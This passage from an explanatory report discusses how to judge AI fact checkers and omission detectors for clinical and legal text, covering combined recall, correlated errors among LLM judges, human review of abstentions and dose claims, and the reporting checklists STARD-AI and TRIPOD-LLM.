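Bedi and colleagues used a related procedure for omissions, where the software has to judge both whether a sentence in the record is important and whether the summary covers it. When they calibrated the importance test and then added an uncalibrated coverage test, the software failed to report 19% to 50% of omissions, against a target of 15%. A fact checker would presumably also miss its target if its developer calibrated the verdicts and later added a filter that skips some claims. Calibrating both tests together met the target, but for the three sets with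 long documents the software had to show reviewers 62% to 72% of the source text, so much that they might as well read all of it.

More warnings don't necessarily lead to more corrections. In a small trial by the same team, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half with the flags. The flags and the clinicians together picked out 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians alone, and reviews took no longer. But by GPT-5's labels of the edited summaries, omissions fell by about the same amount with and without the flags, and clinicians edited flagged hallucinations no more often than unflagged ones.

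### Other ways to raise recall

A second checker can catch some of what the first one misses. If the two miss errors independently and a flag from either counts,

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

Two checkers with recalls of 50% and 60% would together catch 80% of errors if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.36 between their misses, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found among open models, they would catch about 71%.

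Adding still more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another, which is close to what a fact checker does with a claim and a passage. The effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could push it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The items came from a set chosen to study human disagreement and the models are no longer current, so the exact numbers may not apply to a medical or legal checker. A buyer can measure the overlap directly by counting how many known errors both checkers miss.

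People can also review the claims on which the checker abstains, which would have caught most of the errors CLAIMGATE missed. Some checkers can search again before asking a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) describes one that scores how well a passage supports each claim. It accepts claims that score at least 0.80, rejects those that score 0.25 or below, and searches trusted medical websites for evidence on the rest. On 300 biomedical claims, this search raised F1 from 62.0% to 66.7%. A checker that must answer TRUE or FALSE, like Vladika and colleagues', has no middle group of claims to search again or pass to a person.

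A third option is to have people read every claim of the most harmful types, whatever the checker decides. The table compares all three options for the running example, which has 25 missed errors, including five wrong doses. The second checker has a recall of 60% and flags 2% of true claims. The first checker abstains on 100 claims, 15 of them false. The text contains 100 claims about doses. All these numbers are invented, and we assume that reviewers judge every claim correctly.

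| Added step | Extra claims to review | Missed errors left | Wrong doses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Second checker, independent misses | 34 | 10 | 2 |
| Second checker, correlation of 0.36 | 30 | 14 | 3 |
| Review of all abstentions | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Review of all dose claims | 95 | 20 | 0 |

The second checker removes the most errors for each claim reviewed. Reading every dose claim barely improves overall recall, but it is the only step that removes all the wrong doses, and it works however the checkers' mistakes overlap. A hospital should probably start with dose claims. The equivalent for a law firm is reading every case a brief cites, which its lawyers have to do anyway.

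### What a report on a checker must contain

Two medical reporting checklists cover much of what a buyer needs to know. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is for studies of diagnostic tests that use AI. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is for biomedical studies of language models and has 19 main items and 50 subitems.

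| What the buyer needs | STARD-AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| The four counts in the confusion matrix | Yes | No, only the chosen measures |
| The threshold and the reason for it | Yes, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance | Yes, for classification tasks |
| What happened to abstentions | Yes, as "indeterminate" results | Not specifically |
| Whether errors are as common in the test as in real use | Yes | In part |
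| Confidence intervals | Yes | Only a discussion of uncertainty |
| Who labeled the claims and how often they agreed | Labelers' experience, but not agreement | Yes |
| Recall for each type and severity of error | Only how severe the cases were | Only the types of error |
| Intended users and human oversight | Users and their expertise | Yes |
| A random sample of passed claims | Not specifically | Not specifically |
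| How many passed errors readers still find | No | No |

STARD-AI suits a fact checker better than TRIPOD-LLM does on the points that matter most for recall, even though a fact checker isn't a diagnostic test. Vladika and colleagues supplied a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist, yet their main results table gives percentages without the four counts. Neither checklist includes the last two items in the table, so a buyer will have to request them separately.

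Researchers often follow such checklists only in part. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to published studies and found that many left out prompt details and few discussed practical deployment. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage people from using it and that its effect depends on whether journals and regulators adopt it. A hospital or law firm has more leverage because it can refuse to buy a checker until the vendor supplies the numbers.

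### Which uses the checker can support

With those numbers, a buyer can judge each proposed use separately. For a checker with high precision and moderate recall, the conclusions would usually be:

| Use | Suitable? |
|---|---|
| Warning a doctor or lawyer who reads the whole text | Yes, if a test shows that they still find errors the checker passes |
| Finding invented citations before a lawyer reads the cases | Yes |
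| Deciding which documents to recheck first | Yes, if someone also samples the unflagged ones |
| Estimating how often an AI scribe is wrong | Only after correcting for misses and false alarms |
| Letting staff skim or skip unflagged text | Only if the remaining errors are rare and harmless enough to accept |
| Sending a treatment plan or court filing that nobody has read | No |
| Marking passed claims as "verified" | No |
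| Confirming that a document leaves out nothing important | No |

Approval should apply to a particular version of the checker, its sources and the AI that writes the text. When Bedi and colleagues tried three other models as the writer in place of Llama 3.3 70B and recalibrated, the miss rate stayed within the target. But the share of conversation-summary sentences that reviewers had to check rose from 14% to between 38% and 62%. A clinic staffed for the old rate would have had about three to four times as many flags to review than planned.
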